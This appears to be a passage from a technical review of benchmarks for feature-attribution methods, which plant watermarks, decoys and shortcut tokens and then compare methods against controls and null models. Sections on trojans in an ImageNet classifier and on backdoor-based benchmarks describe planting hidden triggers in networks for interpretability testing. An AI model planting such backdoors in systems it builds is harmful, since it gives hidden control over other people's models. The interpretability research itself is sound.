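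artefact: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

bird: ½[(r − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = ½(r − 0.5)

The two add up to ½, so the artefact's share is 1.5 − r. If the network doesn't fully use the bird, the share is higher. SHAP's score for the watermark fell clearly as r rose. The gradient followed the predicted range only on images that contained the watermark. The other artefacts showed no such pattern, even with SHAP.

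At high values of r, though, this yardstick no longer measures reliance. To estimate accuracy from the artefact alone, Zhou and colleagues group images whose artefact regions are identical. At r = 1, all the images in a group have the same label, so the estimate equals the network's full accuracy, whichever features the network uses. Even if the network recognised the birds and ignored the watermark, an attribution map would still have to give the watermark a share of one half. Zhou and colleagues call this result somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. A map that falls outside the range at r = 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence against a method than one that does so at r = 0.6.

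### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues labelled 12,000 beer reviews at random. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. The network used an attention mechanism, which gives each word in a review a weight so that the weights add up to 1. People often interpret these weights as attributions. The network got more than 97% of the labels right, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

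In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review followed the label. Zhou and colleagues changed all the articles in the other half to one randomly chosen article, which made them a non-predictive decoy. They trained each network 11 times. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the useless ones received 12.6%. When the useful articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% on average, but with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. In the first run, nearly all of the attention went to the useful articles, so a designer who trained only once would have reported a success.

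The scores might be low because the network mixes the words together before it calculates attention. A layer first processes the whole review in both directions, so what the network stores for "beer" can include the article in front of it. Attention to "beer" might then be attention to the article. Even if so, the weights would be no better a guide to which words mattered.

They also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. When articles were changed throughout the review, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they still selected almost only articles, but they included some useless ones and missed some useful ones.

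### Relative importance in BAM

Expecting a decoy to get nearly all of the attribution assumes something about its absolute importance, which is hard to justify, as the example with q shows. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) avoids this assumption. Its benchmark, BAM, requires the designer to know only that a feature matters more in one case than in another.

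They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears in every kind of scene, giving 100,000 images. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked both by removing each part:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
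| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The object clearly matters more to the object network, so a good method should give the object's pixels more attribution there than in the scene network. Yang and Kim call this difference in attribution the model contrast score. Using a difference also prevents a method from winning by giving every pixel zero, which would work if the benchmark simply rewarded low attribution for an irrelevant object.

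Two other tests use a single network. The first pastes an object into a scene and counts how often the region it covers receives less attribution than it did in the original scene. Attribution should fall if the object is useless for identifying the scene. The second adds a dog-like pattern, adjusted so that the network's output hardly changes, and counts how often the attribution to the region containing the pattern changes by less than 10%.

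GradCAM did well on all three tests. The plain gradient did well on both single-network tests but had a low contrast score. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that gives cleaner pictures, outlined the dog almost regardless of how much the dog mattered. Most methods gave the dog-like pattern much more attribution in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose a method based on which of these properties they need.

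To vary the dog's importance more finely, they trained ten scene networks, with the dog appearing in one kind of scene for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest was always included, so the dog ranged from a predictive decoy, found only in bamboo forests, to a non-predictive one, found everywhere. When the dog appeared in one to six kinds of scene, removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When it appeared in seven or more, removing it made almost no difference. The networks therefore separate fairly well into two levels of importance, but not into ten.

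Zhou and colleagues object that networks may behave erratically on images unlike their training data, so a drop in accuracy when part of an image is removed may not show which part the network was using. This objection applies most clearly to the images of objects on plain grey. Removing the object leaves a natural scene, although these two networks had never seen a scene without an object.

Another weakness of the single-network test is that the pasted object often lowers the scene network's confidence. Removing the object raised confidence in 86.7% of the images the network had classified correctly. Yang and Kim count only positive attributions, which suits their question. If they had ignored the sign of the attributions, as Zhou and colleagues did, a method could have been right to highlight the object.

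### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues planted rarer signals in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when it meets a particular trigger. They planted twelve in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured how often each trigger produced the planted answer in new images:

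| Type | Triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the image | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

They used a standard software library to run 16 attribution tools on the patch trojans. The conditions were favourable because every test image contained a trigger, and someone looking for an unknown fault would not have such images. They scored each tool by the correlation between its map and a mask over the patch, across 100 images and two networks, with an edge detector as a control.

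Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though the gradient, LIME and three other tools did modestly better than the detector on average. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features, so its success here may not carry over to other faults.

The success rates are good evidence that the networks respond to the patches, but they don't show that the networks use every pixel in the mask. The patches were 64 × 64 pixels in 224 × 224 images. If a network used only the top row of pixels in the patch, a perfect attribution map would have a correlation of 0.12 with the mask. The mask can also omit parts of the image that the network needs. The green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but is not meant to affect other objects. The network therefore needs both the star and the wallet, but a mask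 over the patch covers only the star.

The attribution test was a preliminary to the main study. In the main study, nine other tools generated images meant to resemble the triggers, and people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With the best tool, they were right 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that results from twelve trojans may be sensitive to the experimental design, and that it is unclear how strongly a failure should count against a tool. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) later added four trojans whose triggers the contestants did not know.

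### How other choices could have changed the results

The three benchmarks differ in almost every property of the signal:

| | Bird photographs | BAM | Trojan patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Varies with the artefact | A third to a half of the scene | 8% of the image |
| Position | Fixed region in each run | Random | Random |
| Link with the label | Perfect, and the only one at r = 0.5 | None, or a dog in one to ten of the ten scene classes | Strong, but in about 1 training image in 3,000 |
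| Ease of learning | 70% of networks passed 95% accuracy | The scene alone is enough | 92–98% success |

The size and position of the planted signal can change how attribution methods rank. Lin and colleagues planted grey squares of three sizes, either in a corner or at random positions, and measured how well a box around each method's hot spot overlapped the square. On one network, occlusion had the best overlap of seven methods (0.54) when a 60 × 60 square was in the corner, but the worst (0.10) when the square was at random positions. The overlap for a combination of GradCAM and guided backpropagation rose from 0.37 to 0.70. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the change may be due to chance. Even so, occlusion might not lead in the trojan benchmark if the patch were a different size or in a fixed place.

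BAM seems less vulnerable to this. Yang and Kim varied the size and position of the objects and found that the contrast score was robust to both. This may be because the score compares the same pixels in two networks, so any advantage a method gets from the object's size or position largely cancels out.

How strongly a planted signal correlates with the label affects whether the network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available to a network as its correlation with the true label rose. But *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that prefer a feature that predicts the label less well but is easier to pick up, for instance because it covers more pixels. In BAM, a designer could have randomised the scene labels before adding the dog. The network would then have needed the dog, and methods whose attributions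 barely changed between networks might have shown a larger contrast.

Zhou and colleagues' random labels remove that uncertainty, but they watermarked only the positive class, so the methods had to explain negative predictions by the absence of a watermark. If they had given each class its own watermark, every image would have contained something to highlight, and LIME in particular might have scored better on the negative images.

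Casper and colleagues had a practical reason to score attribution tools only on patch triggers. A style trigger covers the whole image, so it leaves no region to mask. Their natural-object triggers do occupy a region, but they worked less than half the time. If they had included these objects, they would have needed to score only the images in which the trigger changed the model's answer, because in the others an attribution map that ignored the trigger object, such as a fork, could well have been correct.

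## Choosing how visible the signal is and what to compare it with

Even when a network is known to use a decoy, an attribution method may highlight the decoy for another reason. A pale logo on a darker photograph has sharp edges and high pixel values, and some methods score such regions highly whatever the network has learned. If the network also uses the logo, the benchmark counts the high score as a success, although the score may have little to do with the network.

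This doubt applies to a well-known 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who examined an image classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back through its computation and divides it among the pixels. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and they concluded that the classifier was using it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether LRP and similar methods would highlight a watermark even if it carried no information about the class.

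### Watermarks on cats and dogs

They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the data:

- **Predictive watermark:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry a pale, translucent logo near the top of the picture.
- **Non-predictive watermark:** half of the dogs and half of the cats carry it.
- **No watermark:** none of the pictures carries it.

The watermark is on half of all the pictures in both the predictive and the non-predictive version, so only its link with the label differs. For each version, Clark and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks, combining five random splits of the data with five random starting points. They tested each network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUC times 100, where 50 is chance:

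| Training data | Predictive test set | Non-predictive test set | No-watermark test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive watermark | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Non-predictive watermark | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row clearly relied on the watermark, since they lost 13 points when it stopped matching the class.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and ran five attribution methods at their default settings. These were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two variants of LRP, called ε and αβ. They scored each map by its relative importance on the watermark:

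RIW = (average attribution per watermark pixel) / (average attribution per pixel in the whole image)

Both averages ignore the sign of the attribution. The logo covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, so a map that spreads its attribution evenly puts 12% of it on the logo and has an RIW of 1. An RIW of 2 means 24%. These are the scores on the watermarked copies, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Method | Predictive in training | Non-predictive in training | Absent from training |
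|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The image itself (no network) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the copies without the watermark, the five methods gave the same pixels average scores between 0.97 and 1.24.

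Adding the watermark to an image raised its integrated gradients score by 0.74 in the predictive networks and by 0.65 in the non-predictive ones, so 88% of the rise remained when the watermark carried no information. For the other methods, between 71% and 88% remained. A benchmark with only a predictive decoy would have produced only the first column of scores, and integrated gradients, with nearly twice the average attribution on the watermark, would have seemed to find the shortcut.

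Clark and colleagues also calculated that, across the predictive and non-predictive networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61–70% of the variation in RIW, while the watermark's role in training explained 2–3%. A method that responded only to predictive watermarks would not produce this imbalance, even though it can't highlight a watermark that isn't there. If it scored 2 when the watermark was both present and predictive, and 1 otherwise, then without noise each factor would explain a third of the variation, and their combination the remaining third.

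The highest scores came from networks trained without watermarks. Their AUC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test images carried a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output, and some attribution to it was correct under the reliance definition. The non-predictive networks are a better control because their AUC barely changed between test sets. But even they may use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to subtract the logo from the animal beneath it. A designer can test a control by measuring how much its output changes when the watermark is added to an image.

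### Bright pixels and dark ones

To find out what drew the attribution, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks on the same pictures with the scale reversed, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The networks performed as well as before. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less attribution than the same pixels received when it was absent, and so did integrated gradients in networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more.

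The reversal can come from the pixel values but not from the edge detector, whose output is the same under either scale. As with the black and white patches earlier, a method that multiplies a slope by a pixel's distance from zero gives more weight to whichever colour has the higher number. The result therefore counts against these methods as people commonly configure them, and a different baseline input might have changed it.

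A second experiment used a signal that covers the whole picture. Clark and colleagues separated 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation. In the predictive version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these images reached an AUC of 96.8, which dropped to 64.3 when lightness no longer matched the class. Darkening and brightening were equally informative, yet four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved as one would hope, giving the channel slightly more attribution for both changes, and only in networks that had learned the link.

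Both experiments used one standard type of network. Clark and colleagues also didn't control the information in the animals themselves, so they can't rule out that a cat's face sometimes received as much attribution as the logo. They found that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut, but the maps may still contain some trace of what the network learned.

### When the examiner does not know the artefact

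Clark and colleagues knew which pixels to examine, but someone auditing a real network often does not know what might be wrong with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compares the two situations. The data were hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

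They counted a network as reliant if adding the artefact to images of other classes switched its prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class. Then they measured how closely each attribution map resembled a map of the artefact alone, using SSIM, a visual similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005, and they treated 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity.

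| Images, artefact and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag, reliant network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, tag, reliant network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur, reliant network | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

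The scores for the tag are nearly as high in normal networks as in networks that rely on it, so comparing them only with scores for unrelated images makes every score look like a success. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag more closely in networks that did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest score for the tag in both kinds of network, so a benchmark without normal networks would have ranked it first and missed its false alarms.

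All four methods did badly on the blur. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues say this is because the blur is hard to see, but it also covers far more of the image than the tag does. A network could recognise a blurred background from a few spots, and an accurate map of those spots would look little like a map of the whole background. To isolate the effect of visibility, a designer would need to compare a faint tag with a bold one of the same size.

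To imitate an auditor who doesn't know about the artefact, the researchers took images without it and compared maps from networks that relied on it with maps from normal networks. If the maps are similar, the auditor has little to notice. For networks that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity score was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35–0.39 with the other three methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. They still conclude that none of the methods reveals the fault. They may be right, since a map can change without showing that the network relies on a tag. But maps from two normal networks trained from different seeds might differ just as much, and the scores mean little without that comparison.

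The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. When a network relied on an artefact, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible artefacts. Only people who had received the warning and saw results from TCAV clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone has to suspect an artefact before TCAV can test for it.

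*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how far the negative result extends. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some types may detect unknown shortcuts.

### Replacing the network with a random one

A network that does not rely on the tag has still learned a great deal about images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested what happens to a map when the learning itself disappears. They used two checks:

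1. **Random weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recompute the map for the same image after each step.
2. **Random labels.** Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

A map that stays the same in the first check does not depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the network. The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. On an ImageNet classifier, their maps barely changed however many layers had random weights.

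For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable in the maps after they had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

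A four-pixel example shows why. The image is (0, 0, 1, 1), with two black background pixels and two white pixels from a pen stroke. Suppose the trained network's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −1) and a random network's is (−2, 1, −1, 2). Input times gradient then gives (0, 0, 2, −1) for the trained network and (0, 0, −1, 2) for the random one. Without signs, both maps show a blank background and a bright stroke, and their rank correlation is 0.78. With signs, they rank the pixels in opposite orders, and the correlation is −1. The shape comes from the image, and the network's contribution is largely in the signs. This also matters for the watermark experiment, because RIW ignores signs. A predictive watermark should push the output towards "dog", while a non-predictive one should not systematically favour either class, so a score that kept the signs might have separated the two better.

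The architecture can also produce edges in the map without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions gave a positive result. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so a map of the gradient outlines objects even if the filter's weights are random.

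### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in these checks usually show only one thing, which is also what a correct map should highlight. On MNIST, a good map of a trained network highlights the digit. A map of an untrained network may highlight it too, because nothing else is in the picture. The two maps can then look alike even if the method responds to the network as it should.

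In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore calculate the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map of image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image comes from that task. They built tasks in which the right answer is only part of what the image shows:

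- The network has to say whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- Each image contains a digit and may also contain a rectangle or a circle. One network names the digit, and the other identifies the added shape.
- Two small photographs appear side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and untrained networks looked different. In the tasks with two objects, the trained network's map highlighted the relevant object, as the gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these checks give no reason to prefer the gradient.

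They do show that guided backpropagation depends on the network in at least one task, but not that the 2018 failure came from the tasks. Randomizing the weights changed the gradient on the same images, so the slope of the output was different, yet the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Both maps can be called correct only by a coarser standard, under which highlighting the right object is enough.

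The formula also makes the check very easy to pass. Yona and Greenfeld accept that the difference for guided backpropagation is about zero on ordinary MNIST. Adding the half-digit task makes the total non-zero, and a designer could add a task in the same way for any method that responds to the network in at least one task. They acknowledge that the condition may be too weak to separate methods. For someone debugging an ordinary classifier, the result on ordinary images matters more.

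Their evidence consists of example maps without scores, and larger experiments suggest the opposite. In BAM, where each image combines an object with a scene, guided backpropagation maps hardly changed with the object's importance. In the hospital-tag experiment, guided backpropagation had the highest similarity to the tag in networks that did not rely on the tag. Still, the objection helps in designing a decoy benchmark, because an untrained network is a poor control if the decoy is the only conspicuous thing in the image.

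### Dead salmon and null networks

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found parts of the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its example, an analysis of 300 film-review sentences finds correlations with the reviews' sentiment inside a language model with random weights.

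A benchmark can go wrong in the same way. If it compares 16 attribution methods with a control at the 5% level, and none is better than the control, it will produce 0.8 false successes on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 56%. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem.

The harder cases involve effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. The hospital tag is similar. A score of 0.65 is enormous next to 0.005 for unrelated images, but unremarkable next to 0.56 for a network that does not rely on the tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends a computational null model: a version of the network without the mechanism in question, which the researcher analyses in exactly the same way. Suppose that a researcher makes B such networks and k of them score at least as high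 as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, none of which reaches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, p is 2/21, or 0.095. The test is valid for any number of null networks, but having fewer of them raises the lowest possible p. If a benchmark has 16 methods and divides the 5% threshold by 16, the threshold becomes about 0.003, which p can't reach with fewer than 319 null networks. All the methods can share these networks. Using that many may be practical if they need no training, but retraining each one takes a lot of compute.

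A method can also have a low p-value without being useful. In the watermark experiment, the difference between predictive and non-predictive networks had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for every method but explained only 2–3% of the variation. Clark and colleagues averaged over five networks and treated the 1,440 test images as the sample, so the p-value measures how consistent the difference is across images but not how much it would vary across newly trained networks.

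### A minimum set of controls

The choice of null model decides which explanation a test can rule out. A decoy benchmark needs at least four controls, all scored in the same way as the methods:

| Control | How to make it | What a similar score would mean | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Give every pixel a random attribution | The size of the mask and the scoring rule explain the result | That the decoy is conspicuous |
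| Edge detector | Filter the image without using a network | The decoy's edges are enough to explain the result | Effects of brightness or colour |
| Untrained network | Keep the architecture, the method and its settings, but use random weights | The result needs no learning | That any trained network would give the same result |
| Non-predictive decoy | Train a new network with the same decoy, equally often, but unrelated to the label | The method highlights a familiar decoy whether or not it carries information | That the network uses the decoy as a suppressor |

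None of these controls can replace the others. In the watermark experiment, random scores would have had an RIW of about 1, and every method would have beaten them. With the reversed scale, the edge detector would have missed the influence of pixel values, so the image itself is a useful fifth control. The non-predictive decoy comes closest to testing what the benchmark is meant to measure, because the two networks differ only in whether the decoy was informative. Benchmark designers should report the difference between the two networks' scores alongside the score for the predictive decoy.

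When a control scores as high as a method, this doesn't show that the method's output is independent of the network. The two might highlight the decoy for different reasons, which the benchmark can't distinguish because the decoy is too easy to find. Clark and colleagues recommend decoys that match the surrounding image in properties such as brightness and contrast. But a network may fail to learn a faint decoy, so after every change in visibility the designer has to check again that the network relies on it. Otherwise a method could get a low score for correctly leaving out a decoy that the network didn't use.

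Another solution is to put two equally visible decoys in every image, as in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, and let only one predict the label. An edge detector will then score both alike. Training a second network with the decoys' roles swapped guards against a method that prefers one shape or colour. A method that scores the predictive decoy higher in both networks must be responding to something the networks learned.

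## Fixing the implementation of each method

Comparing a method with a control is only fair if the method's code and settings stay the same, and the method's name doesn't determine either. "Gradient" and "integrated gradients" each cover many different calculations, so two libraries can both implement the same method correctly when only one ranks the planted feature first.

### Two tokens and one network

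Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient has a separate slope for every number in the list, so someone has to combine the slopes into one score for the token. Suppose that a text has two tokens, A and B, that both have the embedding (1, 1), and that the network computes

f = 0.6a₁ − 0.6a₂ + 0.1b₁ + 0.1b₂

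The gradient is (0.6, −0.6) for A and (0.1, 0.1) for B. Here are six ways to turn this into scores:

| Calculation | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, summed | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| Gradient, averaged | 0 | 0.1 | B |
| Gradient, sum of absolute values (L1) | 1.2 | 0.2 | A |
| Gradient, square root of the sum of squares (L2) | 0.85 | 0.14 | A |
| Integrated gradients, baseline input (0, 0) for each token | 0 | 0.2 | B |
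| Integrated gradients, baseline input (0, 1) for each token | 0.6 | 0.1 | A |

If A were the planted token, a benchmark would pass half of these calculations and fail the other half, even though they all use the same network. Both rankings describe the network correctly. Shrinking A's embedding to zero doesn't change the output, because the two slopes cancel, but replacing A with a word whose embedding is (1, 0) raises the output by 0.6. Whether A matters depends on which of these changes the designer has in mind.

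The same problem arises with colour images, where each pixel has a slope for red, green and blue. Captum, a widely used attribution library for the PyTorch framework, returns the absolute gradient with respect to the inputs, so the user has to combine the channels. Xplique's *Saliency Maps* documents a method that takes the largest of the three. If one pixel has absolute slopes of (0.5, 0, 0) and another has (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the first ranks higher when the largest slope is used, but the second ranks higher when the slopes are added (0.9 against 0.5).

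### Settings that change the result

To make a method's output reproducible, a designer has to fix at least the following:

- the explained output (the logit, which is a class's raw score, the probability or the loss) and the class
- the baseline input, or whatever else stands in for a missing feature
- the number of steps or samples, and the rule for combining them
- whether the scores keep their signs
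- how to combine colour channels or embedding dimensions
- any smoothing or rescaling of the map
- the library and its version

The explained output matters more for some methods than for others. With two classes, a network usually converts a single logit z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the slopes are related by

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so switching from logit to probability can't change how the gradient ranks them. It can change the ranking for integrated gradients, because p varies along the path and the factor gives more weight to points where the network is undecided. With several classes, the slope of class c's probability also depends on the other logits:

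∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × [ ∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ ]

A feature that raises every logit by the same amount gets credit if the designer explains the logit but none if the designer explains the probability. Explaining the loss −log p_c instead of p_c reverses the sign of every slope. The choice of class also affects the result. When the Decoy-MNIST network mistook a 7 for a 3, the swatch may have raised the score for 3 and lowered the score for 7.

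Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses a baseline input of zero by default. Zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but many researchers first subtract the dataset's average colour, which makes zero that average colour. The same line of code can therefore give a black patch no attribution in one project and a lot in another. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* warns that users need to choose the baseline carefully, but the method still produces a map if they don't choose one.

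The number of steps matters because computers approximate the integral in integrated gradients by adding up slopes at a limited number of points. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The exact attribution is 0.993, but the slope at the input is 0.034. With five steps, using the slope at the end of each step gives 0.58, while the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, gives 1.07. With 50 steps, the end-of-step method gives 0.94 and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.99.

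Captum and the library documented in Seldon's *Integrated Gradients* both use 50 steps by default and a more elaborate rule called Gauss–Legendre. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule. Captum can report how far the attributions are from adding up to f(x) − f(x′). That check would expose the 0.58, but it can't detect an unsuitable baseline or the wrong class, because the attributions would still add up correctly to a difference that nobody meant to explain.

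*Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, from the documentation of the library tf-keras-vis, describes a function that covers two methods under one name. The function computes the ordinary gradient when the number of noisy copies is zero and SmoothGrad when it is higher. It also rescales each map by default, which may be harmless when the map is shown as a picture but can distort a score that compares the size of attributions in two networks, as BAM's does.

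### Planted words in BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues measured how much such settings matter when the right answer is known. They used the single-word and ordered-pair shortcuts described earlier, plus one that depends on context, in which a made-up word determines the label only if a second made-up word is also present. They planted each shortcut in short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For each combination of shortcut and dataset, they trained a BERT model, an early transformer with 109 million parameters, and a much smaller LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence.

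The attributions were scored in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens.

For BERT and the single-word shortcut, Bastings and colleagues obtained these precisions with the worst and best settings of each method:

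| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.41–0.99 | 0.39–0.99 | 0.41–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29–0.81 | 0.21–0.99 | 0.16–0.70 |
| LIME | 0.83–0.98 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The gradient's entire range of scores comes from how it combines the embedding dimensions. L1 and L2 both scored 0.99, and averaging scored about 0.4. On SST2, a benchmark that used averaging would have ranked the gradient far below LIME, and one that used L2 would have ranked it slightly above LIME's best setting. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but a gap of more than 0.5 on all three datasets is unlikely to be.

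No way of combining the slopes was best in every case. For the LSTM on the toxicity data, averaging found the single word more often than L2 did (0.59 compared with 0.37). Which method did better also depended on the score. On the ordered pair in the same data, averaging had slightly higher precision (0.60 compared with 0.56) but a worse mean rank (21 compared with 13), because it more often left one of the two words far down the list.

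For integrated gradients on BERT, the choice of baseline input made the largest difference. With logits, precision for the single word in IMDB was 0.59 when the baseline was a zero embedding, 0.99 when it was the embedding of BERT's mask token and 0.28 when it was the embedding of the padding token. Using probabilities instead of logits lowered the mask-token result to 0.80. The switch to probabilities made no difference to the L1 and L2 gradients or to input times gradient, as expected from the formula for two classes.

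On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as input times gradient, to two decimal places, for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Switching between logits and probabilities also made no difference with this baseline, although it did with the other two. A likely reason is that BERT's first layer rescales each token's embedding to a standard size. Moving from zero to the real embedding would then hardly change what the later layers receive, so the path would add almost nothing to the gradient at the input. If this is right, the zero baseline, a common default, is nearly useless for this architecture, even though the code works as intended.

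Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely changed the result for integrated gradients, but raising the number of LIME's perturbed copies by the same amount lifted its precision on the toxicity data from 0.67 to 0.98. LIME's precision also depended on what replaced the removed words. For the context shortcut in SST2, with 3,000 copies, it was 0.88 with the token for unknown words, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when the words were deleted. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works better because it appears during training on the task and the mask token does not.

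Settings can also make a method look worse than it is. In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-word shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time when they averaged over the embedding dimensions. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to the averaging, but that may be only part of the explanation, because their own averaged gradient found the word 41% of the time.

### Backdoors and the choice of settings

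Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried to find settings that would be fair to different kinds of method. They first set out four criteria for a faithful benchmark:

1. The network stays the same throughout the test. Retraining it after deleting pixels breaks this rule.
2. The images stay close to the training data.
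3. The designer can verify the right attribution.
4. The score responds to any change in how well the attribution matches the right answer.

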